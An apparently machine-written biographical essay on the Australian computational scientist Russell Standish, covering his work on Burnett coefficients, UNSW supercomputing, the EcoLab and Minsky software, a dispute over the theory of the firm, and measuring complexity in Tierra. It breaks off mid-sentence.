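# Russell K. Standish: his work in computing and complexity science, and how he came to write on observer selection

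## Training in physics, the UNSW supercomputing unit and consultancy

Russell K. Standish is an Australian computational scientist based in Sydney. He trained as a physicist, ran the supercomputing support unit of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) until 2005, and has since worked as a consultant programmer. People who simulate populations may know his modelling software, EcoLab, and economists may know Minsky, a program he works on with the economist Steve Keen. He has also published experiments on Tierra, a system in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for computer time. Philosophers are more likely to know his 2006 book "Theory of Nothing", or his part in the Everything list, an email forum on the idea that all possible universes exist.

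Three fields recur in his career. Complex systems research studies systems whose properties appear only when many parts interact. In *Artificial life*, Bedau defines artificial life as the attempt to understand living systems by synthesising lifelike behaviour in software, hardware and biochemicals. *Introduction to High Performance Computing* (Edsall and Meltzer, 2025) gives a working definition of high-performance computing as, roughly, any computing that needs more resources than a single laptop or server can provide.

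Most of the dates and duties below come from Standish's own *Curriculum Vitae*. Smith's *Revolutionary research sets out to simplify the evolutionary complexities of life* (2002), a February Sydney Morning Herald article on his artificial-life work, also places him at UNSW, and two of his published papers carry the name of the supercomputing unit. The size of the teams he managed and the details of his commercial work come only from his own account.

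### A doctorate on swarms and fluids

Standish studied physics and mathematics at the University of Western Australia from 1982 to 1985, with an honours project on excited states of helium. He then moved to the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra for a doctorate, which he finished in 1990 under the physicist Denis Evans. He worked on nonequilibrium statistical mechanics, the attempt to derive from the motions of molecules how matter behaves when it is flowing, heating or otherwise out of equilibrium. He ran the computations on ANU's Fujitsu VP100 supercomputer, as he notes at the front of his thesis, *On Various Questions in Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*.

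Half of the thesis concerns swarms, which in this branch of physics are clouds of charged particles drifting through a neutral gas, such as electrons in a discharge tube. Experimenters use them to find out how readily particles collide. They guess a collision cross-section, calculate how a swarm with that cross-section would behave, and adjust the guess until the calculation matches the measurement. Standish concedes in the *Introduction* that this procedure is ambiguous, but it works at low energies, where a particle beam is hard to focus. The other half concerns fluids under stress, and his example is the oil in a bearing, which two moving surfaces shear continuously. The charged particles in a swarm are so sparse that they hardly affect one another, so the equations stay linear in their density, a simplification that isn't possible for a dense fluid.

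### The Burnett coefficients

In ordinary flow, when one layer of fluid slides over another, the drag between them is proportional to the rate of sliding, and the constant of proportion is the viscosity. Heat conduction and diffusion follow the same pattern, in which a force F drives a flux J and a transport coefficient links the two. Macroscopic theory cannot predict this coefficient, so physicists must measure it or calculate it from the forces between molecules.

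Proportionality is only an approximation, good near equilibrium. It fails for very short times and for distances close to the mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, as Standish explains in the thesis section *Nonhydrodynamic Behaviour*. Burnett coefficients measure the corrections. The linear coefficients deal with forces that vary sharply from place to place, and the nonlinear ones with strong forces. Engineers encounter corrections of this kind in thin gases, where the standard Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow are inadequate. The Burnett equations extend the Navier–Stokes equations by one order, but attempts to solve them have run into physical and numerical problems, according to *Beyond Navier Stokes*.

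Standish worked on the nonlinear coefficients. Write the flux as J = L(F)F, and expand L as a power series:

L(F) = B₀ + B₁F + B₂F² + …

Here B₀ is the ordinary transport coefficient. In the system he simulated, reversing the force reverses the current, so B₁ is zero and B₂ gives the first correction. The question was whether B₂ is finite. If it is infinite, no such power series describes the fluid near equilibrium, and the usual method of adding successive small corrections fails at the first one.

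There were good reasons to suspect this. In 1970 Alder and Wainwright had found that a molecule's velocity stays correlated with its earlier velocity for much longer than theorists expected, an effect called a long-time tail. In 1978 Ernst and colleagues showed that for hard spheres, idealised molecules that bounce like billiard balls, this effect makes the stress −ηγ + c|γ|^(3/2), where γ is the rate of shearing, η is the viscosity and c is another constant. The second term has an infinite second derivative at γ = 0, so no power series reproduces it. Real molecules are softer, but most specialists assumed the result would carry over to them. One group announced a paper that would show this, but it never appeared.

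Standish could not settle the question in his thesis. His trial calculation showed that the method was feasible, but a proper test meant repeating it for systems of different sizes, which Standish (1995) called impractical at the processor speeds of the time in the web version of the thesis. He kept working on the problem for most of a decade. His own list, *Publications of Russell Standish*, includes a 1991 conference paper subtitled "Harnessing ANU's hidden supercomputer" and another from 1997 that describes the problem as molecular dynamics' grand challenge. Physical Review E published the full result in 1999 as Standish's *Numerical Evidence for Divergent Burnett Coefficients*.

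The calculation is a molecular dynamics simulation, in which the computer stores the position and velocity of every particle, works out the forces between them, moves them all forward by a tiny time step and repeats. Standish's particles attract each other at a distance and repel strongly up close, following the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula that describes argon fairly well. Each particle also carries a label of +1 or −1, called its "colour". A colour field pushes the +1 particles one way and the −1 particles the other, and the resulting colour current J is the flux under study. The experiment is artificial, but it is attractive because the theory is tractable.

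One could apply stronger and stronger fields and look for the bend in the response. Standish used fluctuations instead. Even a fluid at equilibrium jitters, and the way its random fluctuations die out determines how it would respond to a push. Evans and Lynden-Bell had derived the relevant formula in 1988 by turning the problem round: a feedback mechanism keeps the current near a chosen value, and one records the colour force λ that this takes. That gives a series for the force in terms of the current, L⁻¹(J) = b₀ + b₁J + b₂J² + …, and inverting it gives b₂ = −B₂/B₀⁴. So long as B₀ is finite and not zero, an infinite b₂ means an infinite B₂. The formula for b₂ is

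b₂ = (3Nβ / ⟨ΔJ²⟩²) ∫₀^∞ ⟨λ(s) λ(0) (ΔJ² − ⟨ΔJ²⟩)⟩ ds

where N is the number of particles, β is the inverse temperature, ΔJ is the deviation of the current from its average at the start, and the angle brackets mean an average over many starting points. Put in words, one compares the colour force at one moment with the force a time s later, gives more weight to starting points where the current fluctuated unusually far, and adds up the result over all s. If the correlation dies away quickly the total settles down. With a long enough tail it grows forever.

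An average of this kind needs an enormous number of samples. Standish and Evans had shown in 1993 that a simulation at equilibrium was enough, which cut the work about a hundredfold. The calculation still took four supercomputers eighteen months. Standish ran a separate copy of the fluid on every processor and averaged the copies at the end. He ran the job at the lowest priority, so it used only processor time that nobody else wanted. The simulated fluids had 32, 108 and 256 particles, and the runs totalled nearly half a trillion time steps.

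Two results suggested divergence. The estimates of the coefficient b₂ changed considerably with the number of particles, although b₂ should not depend on how much fluid one simulates. In the 32-particle system, when Standish loosened the feedback on the current, a long-time tail appeared and the integral kept growing. The ordinary linear coefficient, computed for comparison, had settled by a time of 5 in the simulation's units.

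Standish called this strong numerical evidence, which seems fair for the general direction but a little overstated for the limit. Three small systems can show a trend with size but not where it ends, and the largest ran for by far the fewest steps, about 30 billion. The tail was clear only in the smallest system, at one setting of an artificial control that he had tuned for the linear coefficient rather than this one. Agreement with the hard-sphere theory makes the result much more convincing. He pointed out that an expansion around a nonzero current should give finite coefficients, and guessed that such calculations would not be practical for at least another decade.

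Steinigeweg and Prosen later computed a Burnett coefficient for chains of quantum spins and found signs that it grows in proportion to time when transport is diffusive (*Burnett coefficients in quantum many-body systems*, 2013). This growth is of a related sort, but spin chains are very different from Standish's fluid, so the result does not test it.

### From porting code to running a service

By the time the paper appeared, physics had become his sideline. From April 1990 to January 1992 he worked on a joint project of ANU and Fujitsu, adapting scientific programs to run fast on Fujitsu's supercomputers. He spent most of 1992 at the University of Karlsruhe in Germany, where he installed the algebra package Maple and did early work on iterative solvers, which solve large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess.

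UNSW hired Standish in April 1993 as a parallel programming consultant for its CM-5, a computer made by the American company Thinking Machines. The CM-5 split a problem among many processors working at once. One of the largest, at Los Alamos, had 1,024 processors. Los Alamos Science (1994) described the architecture as dramatically different from that of the vector supercomputers scientists had used for two decades. Programs written for vector machines would not simply run faster on a CM-5, so a university that bought one also needed someone to teach its researchers how to use it. Standish administered the machine, taught courses and advised people individually.

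In December 1994 he moved into management, leading a team of 20 to 30 support staff who looked after everything from office PCs to Unix systems across the academic faculties. He helped the unit gain accreditation under ISO 9002, a quality-management standard, and took part in choosing a new high-performance computer for the university. In August 1997 he became the founding director of the High Performance Computing Support Unit, a much smaller group of system administrators, and stayed until March 2005.

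The unit existed to help researchers whose calculations were too large for their desktop computers. *OpenMP in the Field* (2003), by Standish, Chee and Smeds, describes some of this work. OpenMP is a set of instructions that programmers add to existing code to mark the parts that can run in parallel. A few lines are enough in easy cases. Standish and his colleagues wrote about harder cases that took some lateral thinking, and they reported failures as well as successes.

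A unit like this also has to help choose the machines, which was hard around 2000. A vector computer applies one operation to a long row of numbers at once and has expensive, very fast memory to supply them. A shared-memory multiprocessor (SMP) connects several ordinary processors to a common memory. It is cheaper, but its processors can spend much of their time waiting for data. Standish compared the two designs in a 2001 conference paper, "SMP vs Vector: a Head-to-head comparison".

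In one standard benchmark of the period, a Cray T3E needed 256 ordinary processors to match 32 vector processors in an NEC SX-4, and it ran 13 times slower than its theoretical peak, according to PPPL's *Benchmarks of Vector and RISC/cache-based parallel supercomputers*. The T3E did not share its memory as an SMP does, but traffic between processor and memory is a bottleneck in both. But vector machines were disappearing from the market. Bell and Robinson (2001), in *Shared-Memory Vector Systems Compared*, counted two shared-memory models still on sale, against at least five a few years earlier. A university that chose one risked writing software for a design with no successor.

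Standish also ran into the limits of parallel machines in his own research. In *Re: parallel Swarm* (2002), a mailing-list post, he reported that he had spread an evolutionary ecology model across processors by dividing up its map. He knew of no general way to distribute agents, the units of a simulation that each follow their own rules. A map is easy to divide because each patch interacts mostly with its neighbours, but agents may move and interact with any other agent. His group planned to work on the problem that year within EcoLab.

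### Conferences and honorary posts

While running computing services, Standish also organised meetings in the fields that interested him. He chaired Complex Systems '98 at UNSW, whose theme ran from ecology to economics. In December 2002 he chaired Artificial Life VIII, part of the main international conference series on the subject. He edited its proceedings for MIT Press with Mark Bedau and Hussein Abbass.

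The federal government announced that a third of the Australian Research Council's funds for 2003 would go to four priority areas, including complexity. The Academy of Science objected to the lack of consultation, as Smith reported, while complexity researchers celebrated. Standish's CV lists applications to the council for visualisation equipment, a computing cluster and a research network on complex systems, but not their outcomes.

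He also held an honorary position in UNSW's School of Mathematics, as an adjunct associate professor from 2002 to 2009 and a visiting professor from 2009 to 2015, so he kept a university affiliation for ten years after leaving the supercomputing unit.

### High Performance Coders

His CV lists 2006 as the starting year of his consultancy, High Performance Coders, but an old encyclopedia entry gives 2005, the year he left the unit. The firm offers programming for scientific and engineering computing, including work with parallel code, graphics processors, computing clusters and agent-based modelling. The CV also lists several engineering posts at other companies alongside the consultancy.

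His early consultancy work was in finance. Between 2006 and 2008 he sped up and parallelised a credit-risk engine called BoundaryRider for Credit Risk Systems. Such programs generate many random market scenarios, value a bank's contracts in each one, and estimate what the bank would lose if the other parties failed to pay. The problem had a similar structure to his earlier work, in which he spent eighteen months averaging independent copies of a simulated fluid.

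After a year at Silverbrook Research, Standish joined the Roads and Traffic Authority of New South Wales, where from October 2009 to August 2012 he wrote software to help engineers coordinate the traffic lights along a main road. He worked on server-side code at Jolata from 2015 to 2017. In 2018 and 2019 he worked at Turms.AI, using neural networks and other machine-learning methods to detect anomalies in network logs. His longest job of this period was at Rapiscan, where he worked from 2019 to 2024 on ScanOS, the software that controls X-ray scanning machines and processes their data.

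None of these jobs required him to publish, but he kept writing papers on networks, evolution, economics and programming technique. His most recent listed papers, both from 2026, are one on the complexity of graphs and one on diversity that he submitted to that year's artificial-life conference.

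## Building simulation software: EcoLab and Minsky

EcoLab is both a model of an evolving ecosystem, which Standish first published in 1994, and the C++ software he wrote to run it. Ecologists already had equations for a fixed set of species that compete with or eat one another. Standish let new species appear while the model was running.

### The population equation

With all its terms, the equation reads

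dnᵢ/dt = rᵢnᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼnᵢnⱼ + mutate(μ, r, n) + γ∇²nᵢ

The left side is the rate at which the population nᵢ of species i changes. The growth rate rᵢ is births minus deaths when no other species interferes. The number βᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. It is negative if j competes with i or eats it, and positive if i feeds on j. Each βᵢᵢ is negative, which stops a species' population from growing forever. Standish adds the β term in *Statistics of Certain Models of Evolution* (1999) and subtracts it in *Ecolab, Webworld and self-organisation* (2004), but this only reverses the signs of the βs.

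The first two terms are the Lotka–Volterra equations, standard in ecology since the 1920s. The mutation term makes the model evolve. Each species produces mutants in proportion to nᵢrᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is its mutation rate. Every mutant counts as a new species whose growth rate, interactions and mutation rate differ at random from its parent's, so the system of equations gets longer as the program runs. The migration term applies when the model has a map divided into cells. Individuals move from crowded cells to emptier neighbours at a rate set by γ.

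An example with invented numbers shows how the first two terms work. Two species compete for food, with r₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0.08. Each limits its own growth with βᵢᵢ = −0.001 and the other's growth half as strongly, with β₁₂ = β₂₁ = −0.0005. Alone, the first would level off at 100 and the second at 80. If they start together with 100 of the first and 10 of the second, then in one time step the first changes by 10 − 10 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the second by 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.5 = +0.2. EcoLab keeps populations as whole numbers, so it rounds the second's new population of 10.2 up to 11 with a probability of 20% and otherwise down to 10. A species that reaches zero is extinct, and the program removes it. Here both species survive, at around 80 and 40, where their rates of change are zero. In general, this balance point is −β⁻¹r.

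If the species instead harm each other twice as much as they harm themselves, with β₁₂ = β₂₁ = −0.002, the formula still gives a balance point, at populations of 20 and 40, but the slightest disturbance moves the populations away from it. Whichever species gets ahead suppresses the other, which then competes less, so the first gets further ahead. Starting from populations of 100 and 10, the second species loses 1.3 in the first step and soon dies out.

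### Ecosystems on the edge

Large ecosystems contain many possible loops of this kind. Standish estimated in 1999 that an ecosystem of n species with randomly chosen coefficients has a 4⁻ⁿ chance of having a stable balance point. For ten species, that is less than one in a million. Real ecosystems don't need a stable balance, since predator and prey numbers can cycle as long as neither species dies out. But the chance that all the species persist also shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

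Standish concluded that mutation keeps adding species until the food web becomes unstable, and extinctions then cut it back. The physicist Per Bak had described a similar process in a sandpile, where falling grains steepen the slope until an avalanche flattens it. He called this self-organised criticality. Its usual sign is a power law, in which avalanches of every size occur but each doubling in size makes them rarer by the same factor.

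The physicist Mark Newman built a model in which random outside stresses kill off species, and it produced power laws without any interaction between species. Standish rebuilt it in EcoLab without Newman's rule that the number of species stays constant. The number exploded, and settled down only when he made the stresses grow with it, roughly as competition does in EcoLab. He argued that Newman's fixed number had substituted for the interactions missing from the model.

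Webworld also adds new species to a changing food web, but Drossel, Higgs and McKane (2001), in *The Influence of Predator-Prey Population Dynamics*, found no evidence of self-organised criticality in it. Standish programmed his own version and didn't find any either. He suggested that Webworld's predators, which keep shifting their effort towards better prey, leave a sparse web with few loops through which extinctions can spread.

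His evidence that EcoLab itself is critical is mixed. At higher mutation rates, species lifetimes follow a power law, but the power-law tail disappears as the mutation rate falls. This is a problem because the theory strictly applies only as the mutation rate approaches zero. Standish acknowledged that noise might be hiding the tail, and he put more weight on a separate study by Newth and colleagues of the food web's structure.

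### The fragmentation ratchet

In 2002 Standish tried raising and lowering the migration rate, as if continents were drifting apart and rejoining. He expected the number of species to rise during isolation and fall on contact. Instead it held steady during isolation and rose on contact, climbing from one cycle to the next. He couldn't reproduce this in the next version of EcoLab, and didn't know whether he had found a real effect or a programming error.

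He returned to the question in April 2026 with *Fragmentation is a diversity ratchet*. Its experiment uses a map of four cells. Migration alternates between 500,000 time steps at a rate of 10⁻³ and 500,000 with none, while a comparison run keeps the rate at 10⁻³ throughout. Standish gave all species the same fixed migration rate because species born during isolation would otherwise have inherited rates close to zero and stayed put when migration resumed.

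When migration stops, the cells evolve separately and the number of species climbs faster. When it resumes, species that evolved apart meet and many die out. Those that die out tend to have links to many others, while specialists that depend on only a few are more likely to survive. This leaves a more loosely connected food web, which can hold more species. The ecologist Robert May had shown in 1972 that a randomly assembled ecosystem of d species is sure to be stable only if d < 1/σ², where σ measures the spread of interaction strengths, so halving σ² doubles the limit on d.

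Diversity drops at each reunion, but each rebound takes it higher than the last. Standish calls this a ratchet because the gain remains after the drop. Over the whole run, the number of species grew faster than under constant migration.

He also ran the model without a map for 10 million steps, starting from 100 species. Diversity grew almost linearly, in proportion to σ^−2.346, where May's limit would give σ^−2. He had previously found that diversity hovered around an average unless he biased mutation towards specialists. He thinks those earlier runs may have been too short, since the trend takes more than a million steps to appear. A run that now takes a few hours on a laptop would have been a major supercomputing job in 2002.

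Some runs on larger maps hadn't finished when Standish wrote the paper, and the exponent he measured on maps disagrees with the one above by a factor of two. He doesn't explain the discrepancy, though mixing up σ and σ² somewhere would produce exactly that factor. He shows the ratchet for one map size and gives no average over repeated runs. The timing also matches what he had expected in 2002 rather than what he saw then, so the earlier result remains unexplained.

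Standish compares the result with the history of life since Pangaea, the supercontinent that existed 250 million years ago. Diversity had levelled off before the mass extinction of that time, and grew almost exponentially as the continents later separated. He rightly calls this "circumstantial evidence at best", because Pangaea broke up only once and much else changed too. A better test might be an archipelago whose islands joined and separated as sea levels changed during the ice ages. He also warns conservationists not to take comfort from the result, because evolution replaces lost species far too slowly to help on a human timescale.

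### From a model to a toolkit

By then EcoLab had long been useful for modelling more than ecosystems. Around 2000, agent-based modellers could choose Swarm, which worked with Objective-C and later Java, or Repast, which used Java. Neither offered much to C++ programmers. In *EcoLab* (2003), Standish and Leow describe EcoLab as a toolkit for these programmers, with a design heavily influenced by Swarm.

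A user writes the model as a single C++ class (a bundle of data and the procedures that act on it) and adds one line to connect it to Tcl, a simple scripting language. A short script can then set the starting values, run 100,000 steps and print an average every thousand. Changing one line turns the printed numbers into a live graph. The user can also click through a running model to look inside any object in it. Another command saves the complete state of the model so it can resume later. Anyone sharing a supercomputer needed a feature like this, and Standish and Leow give a script that stops after less than three hours, saves its work and rejoins the queue. By 2003 five quite different modelling projects had used the toolkit.

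All this depends on Classdesc, a tool that Standish developed with Duraid Madina. To save a simulated jellyfish to disk, a program needs a description of the jellyfish's data fields (position, velocity, radius and colour). Java keeps such descriptions while a program runs, but a C++ compiler discards most of them. Without Classdesc, C++ programmers had to write the saving routine by hand and revise it whenever the model changed, which happens often in research.

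Classdesc reads the class definitions before compilation and generates the routine automatically. Standish and Madina explain in *Classdesc and Graphcode* that the generated code processes each part of the jellyfish in turn, and if a part is itself an object, the code processes that object's parts too, until it reaches plain numbers. The same method gives Tcl access to every part of the model. Classdesc handles pointers poorly because a pointer is a bare memory address, which may lead to one object, a whole row of them or nothing, and Classdesc can't determine which.

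Standish and Madina admit that they would probably have used SWIG, an older tool, if they had known about it when they built EcoLab. They still prefer Classdesc for exploring a running model, because SWIG makes the programmer list the objects to expose. Standish kept developing Classdesc and published a version for the newer C++11 standard in 2016.

### Going Stupid

In 2005 Steven Railsback and colleagues devised StupidModel, a deliberately trivial simulation for comparing modelling toolkits. Its "bugs" wander over a grid looking for food, with at most one bug per square. The model has sixteen versions, which add features step by step. Standish built all sixteen for *Going Stupid with EcoLab* (2008). He used the current release of EcoLab so that he wouldn't be tempted to fix weaknesses as he found them, although he did patch one component. For versions 10 and 11 he put 4,000 bugs on a 200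 × 200 grid and stopped every program after the same number of updates.

| | Repast | Mason | Swarm | EcoLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, version 16 | 753 | 816 | 2,174 | 662 |
| Seconds, version 10, graphics off | 3.5 | 3.4 | 71 | 3.9 |
| Seconds, version 11, graphics off | 32.7 | 21.3 | 165 | 14.9 |
| Seconds, version 16, graphics on | 44 | 40.5 | 402 | 1,014 |

Without graphics, EcoLab, a C++ system, ran about as fast as Repast and Mason, another Java toolkit. Standish took this as evidence against the belief that Java is slow. With graphics on, EcoLab was more than twenty times slower than either. It drew every bug and empty square as a separate shape through Tk, the graphics library that accompanies Tcl. The time fell to 67 seconds when EcoLab drew the whole grid as one image, stored the food data more compactly and left out a histogram.

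The first parallel version always ran slower on several processors than on one, because Graphcode, the part of EcoLab that spreads a model over processors, spent so long copying neighbouring cells between them. This was partly due to a flaw that listed each cell for copying many times, which the simulated bugs' unusually large neighbourhoods exposed. A later version avoided most of the copying by having the processors duplicate some of the work.

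### Minsky and the problem of money

Slow graphics matter more in a program like Minsky, which people use by drawing. Steve Keen, who studies debt and financial crises, designed Minsky and named it after the American economist Hyman Minsky. Standish is the lead programmer, according to Wikipedia's *Minsky (economic simulator)*, and he built it partly on EcoLab code.

Programs for system dynamics, the study of how quantities build up and drain away, usually represent a model as a flowchart. Boxes represent stocks, such as water in a tank, and arrows represent flows between them. This works well for water, since whatever leaves one tank enters another, but money is harder to show this way because a bank deposit is both an asset to the customer and a debt to the bank.

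Suppose Ann pays Ben $100, and they use different banks. Ann's bank now owes her $100 less, and Ben's bank owes him $100 more. To compensate Ben's bank, Ann's bank transfers $100 of reserves, the money that banks hold at the central bank. A flowchart of the payment therefore needs two arrows that always carry the same amount, one from Ann's deposit to Ben's and one from her bank's reserves to his bank's. If the modeller forgets the second arrow, the diagram still looks fine and the program still runs, but in the model Ann's bank has gained $100 and Ben's bank has lost $100.

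A Godley table, which takes its name from the British economist Wynne Godley, uses double-entry bookkeeping to prevent this. Each bank gets its own table, with a column for every account and a row for every kind of transaction. Here is the row for Ann's payment in both banks' tables:

| | Reserves (asset) | Customer's deposit (liability) | Assets minus liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's bank | −$100 | −$100 | 0 |
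| Ben's bank | +$100 | +$100 | 0 |

If the modeller leaves out the reserves, the row doesn't balance, so the mistake is visible at once. Minsky adds up each column to get the equation for how that account changes over time. The table is the program's unique feature, according to its page on the open-source hosting site SourceForge. The rest of a Minsky model is a flowchart, and a careful modeller could get the same equations from the flowchart's arrows alone. The table also can't show whether the economics is right, since a model that balances can still be wrong about why people borrow.

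### Paying for it

The project began in 2011 with a $128,000 grant from the Institute for New Economic Thinking. In a piece carried by Mike Norman Economics (2012), Keen explained that the grant paid for about 10 to 20 hours of Standish's time a week. By then this had added up to three or four months of programming, and Keen described the program as functional but in its infancy. He ran a Kickstarter campaign from 9 February to 17 March 2013, and the Friends Provident Foundation later gave another grant.

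Like EcoLab, early versions of Minsky used Tcl/Tk for their interface, although Standish had already found that toolkit slow. According to the timeline in Ravelation's *The map should match the territory*, a JavaScript-based interface replaced it in Minsky 3.0, ten years after the first release. Ravelation is a company founded in 2024 to sell Ravel and RavelSim. Ravel, begun in 2014, is a data-analysis tool that plugs into Minsky, and RavelSim is a ready-to-install edition of Minsky. Minsky's source code remains free, but users who don't want to compile it are asked to subscribe.

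Ravel hasn't done as well as Keen hoped. In an undated post, *What to do about Ravel?*, he wrote that it needed fine-tuning and marketing, and that he lacked the money for either. Keen and Standish were still going through bug reports and requests together in February 2026, according to SourceForge's *Activity for Minsky*. The following month, Keen opened a request for AI integration and posted a recording of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, operating Ravel.

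### The theory of the firm

Before working on Minsky, Keen and Standish attacked the textbook theory of competition, which holds that when many firms sell the same product, the price falls to marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. One common derivation assumes that each firm is too small to affect the price. In *Profit Maximization, Industry Structure, and Competition* (2006) they object, following the economist George Stigler, that an extra unit lowers the price by the same amount whoever makes it. They argue that profit-seeking firms end up charging the monopoly price, however many of them there are. Their first simulation, in *Emergent Effective Collusion in an Economy of Perfectly Rational Competitors* (2004), sets the price at 100 − Q/100 for a total output of Q, and the cost of each unit at 50. Perfect competition would give 5,000 units at a price of 50, and a monopoly 2,500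 at 75. Each round, every firm raises or lowers its output by a small step, then repeats the move if its profit rose and reverses it if its profit fell. Once enough firms happen to cut output together, the price rises and cutting becomes profitable, so the firms all come to cut output, without communicating, until the total reaches 2,500.

The economist Paul Anglin replied in *On the proper behavior of atoms* (2008) that Standish and Keen had computed their derivatives incorrectly and confused a single firm with the whole mass of firms. He was right about at least one derivative. They had assumed that when industry output rises by one unit, each firm's output also rises by one, which is impossible with more than one firm. In *Comment on "On the proper behavior of atoms" by Paul Anglin* (2013), they conceded the error and offered a new derivation in which the firms' changes add up to one.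 This repairs the algebra, but a firm still controls only its own output, and they accept that one firm could gain by expanding at the others' expense. They answer that the others would react and wipe out the gain. That sounds more like a theory of unspoken collusion than a refutation of the textbook, which already allows for collusion. The simulated result is also fragile. Output returns to the textbook level if between a quarter and a half of the firms act against their own evidence, if only a tenth of a large group adjust in any round, or if the steps are large enough. Standish and Keen had said in 2004 that such irregularities may well operate in real markets, and that they were not predicting monopoly prices there.

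## Measuring the complexity of digital organisms and networks

EcoLab's species are only lists of numbers, so the model can show evolution producing more species but not more complex ones. To study complexity, Standish turned to Tierra, whose organisms are programs that copy themselves. The programs are written in a special language of 32 instructions and share a memory called the "soup". Some evolve into parasites, which reproduce by using a neighbour's code.

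Tierra and Avida, a similar system that Tierra inspired, both produce a burst of new forms and then peter out. Life on Earth has kept producing new forms for about four billion years, which researchers call open-ended evolution. At the Artificial Life VII conference, they listed 14 open problems for their field. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish counted six that bear on open-ended evolution. Most people equate it with growing complexity. He thought the two might be different, but he studied complexity because its growth most closely resembles what happened on Earth, and so he needed a way to measure it.

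### Counting equivalent descriptions

A program's length is easy to measure, but a long program may consist mostly of instructions that do nothing. Counting parts has a similar weakness. Standish (2008) points out in *Concept and Definition of Complexity* that a sandpile has an enormous number of parts but isn't complex. Counting only distinct parts can give a shopping list and a Shakespeare play the same complexity, since both use the same 26 letters.

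Computer scientists have a more careful measure, Kolmogorov or algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million repetitions of "ab" score low because a short loop can print them all. A random string has no pattern, so the program has to contain the whole string. Random typing therefore scores higher than a passage of Shakespeare of the same length, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann objected that random strings ought to contain no information.

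Standish's answer, in *On Complexity and Emergence* (2001), was to bring in an observer who decides which descriptions mean the same thing. In "Romeo and Juliet", Juliet says that her ears have not yet drunk a hundred words of Romeo's. If a printer changed "drunk" to "heard", most theatregoers wouldn't notice, so for them both texts are the same play. An actor who had often played the scene might disagree. The complexity of x is

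C(x) = lim [ℓ log₂N − log₂ω(ℓ, x)] as ℓ → ∞

where N is the number of symbols in the alphabet and ω(ℓ, x) is the number of descriptions of length ℓ that the observer takes to mean x. The first term is the length of the description in bits, and the second subtracts the part of it that could have been different. The limit allows for descriptions of different lengths. Once a description has ended, the observer ignores whatever follows, so each extra symbol adds the same amount to both terms and cancels.

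To a human reader, one random string is much like another. Nearly all strings fall into the class "gibberish", so ω is close to N^ℓ and the complexity of a random string is close to zero. If the observer is instead a computer that treats two programs as equivalent when they print the same output, the formula gives Kolmogorov complexity to within a constant.

Complexity now depends on the observer, which is a drawback. Standish accepts this and compares complexity with entropy, which depends on the large-scale quantities a physicist chooses to describe a gas. But any two physicists who choose the same quantities will calculate the same entropy. The comparison is sound but limited, because physicists customarily use temperature and pressure, whereas researchers have not agreed on which properties of a digital organism matter.

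### Six billion instructions of Tierra

For Tierra, Standish treated two programs as equivalent if they behave identically. Suppose an organism has 80 instructions. Each is one of 32 possibilities and takes 5 bits, so the program takes 400 bits. If 20 of the instructions could be anything without affecting the organism's behaviour, there are 32²⁰ equivalent programs, and the logarithm of that number is 100 bits. Subtracting this from 400 bits gives a complexity of 300 bits, or 60 instructions.

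The behaviour of a Tierran organism is harder to determine, because it depends on the organism's neighbours. A jump instruction makes the processor search the soup for a matching pattern, and the nearest match may lie inside another organism. Standish therefore ran Tierra for 6 billion instructions, collected the organisms that evolved and set them against one another in pairs, using a simulator that ran the contests nearly a thousand times faster than Tierra could. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, an earlier methods paper, lists what was recorded for each contest: whether the organism reproduced once, repeatedly or not at all, what offspring it had, how long it took, and how often it matched patterns in its opponent. Standish counted organisms with the same results against every opponent as one type, which gave him 26 types.

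He then had to count the programs equivalent to each type. Random sampling was impractical because, in the 80-instruction example, only one program in 32⁶⁰ would qualify. Instead he changed one instruction at a time, kept the mutants that still behaved the same way, and changed those in turn, usually stopping after two steps. Where almost any change was harmless, he sampled at random rather than following every branch. The search took nearly 8 years of processor time, spread over about three months at a supercomputing facility.

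He also tried a much cheaper estimate, which counts only the positions where every possible change alters the behaviour. This took about 3 hours of processor time. At worst, the full estimate was 58% higher than the cheap one. That is a large error for a single organism, but both estimates give the same picture of the run. These are four of the 26 types, with complexity in instructions:

| Length | First appeared (millions of instructions) | Cheap estimate | Full estimate |
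|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | 0 | 62 | 70.0 |
| 236 | 359 | 48 | 63.8 |
| 194 | 2,461 | 27 | 42.8 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 28 | 34.3 |

Standish had allotted processor time in proportion to length, so that long programs were not at a disadvantage, and organisms grew from 80 to 526 instructions within the first 1.4 billion steps. The extra instructions were junk, and complexity did not rise. If anything it fell, since the ancestor scored highest of all and every type that first appeared after 2.4 billion steps scored below 44.

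This was a single run, and Standish noted that it was not especially long. Useful code might take much longer to accumulate in the junk. He stressed that a different definition of behaviour would give different numbers. His contests involved only two organisms at a time. Some Tierran parasites need accomplices, but he argued that such behaviour still affects the pairwise results. The search can reach an equivalent program only through a chain of harmless single changes, so it may miss some and make an organism look more complex than it is.

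### Why Avida gave a different answer

Complexity did rise in Avida. In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) followed a population of 3,600 programs, each 100 instructions long. In one episode, a single evolutionary advance over 203 generations raised the complexity by about 6 instructions. They argue that some growth in complexity is inevitable in a large asexual population if the environment and program length stay fixed. A mutation that damages useful code dies out with the program carrying it, while one that adds something useful spreads, and positions that once varied freely become fixed. They compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts molecules by letting only some through a door.

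Standish had already objected to earlier Avida results of this kind because Avidan organisms don't interact directly and the experimenters reward them for computing set functions, which weights the system heavily towards gaining information. The objection is fair, but it limits what the Avida result means for open-ended evolution without making the result wrong. Tierra doesn't contradict the result either. A Tierran organism's environment consists largely of other organisms and changes whenever they do, so code that protected it against one parasite may be useless once that parasite has gone. The organism's length can change too, so neither of the conditions in the argument holds.

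### Length, randomness and missing mutations

Standish next looked for conditions in which Tierra might do better. In its original form every organism got an equal share of processor time, so short programs reproduced faster and evolution stripped the organisms down. With time in proportion to length they filled up with junk. For *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra*, Standish tried settings in between, making processor time proportional to the length raised to a power between 0.9 and 1. This time he used a per-site estimate,

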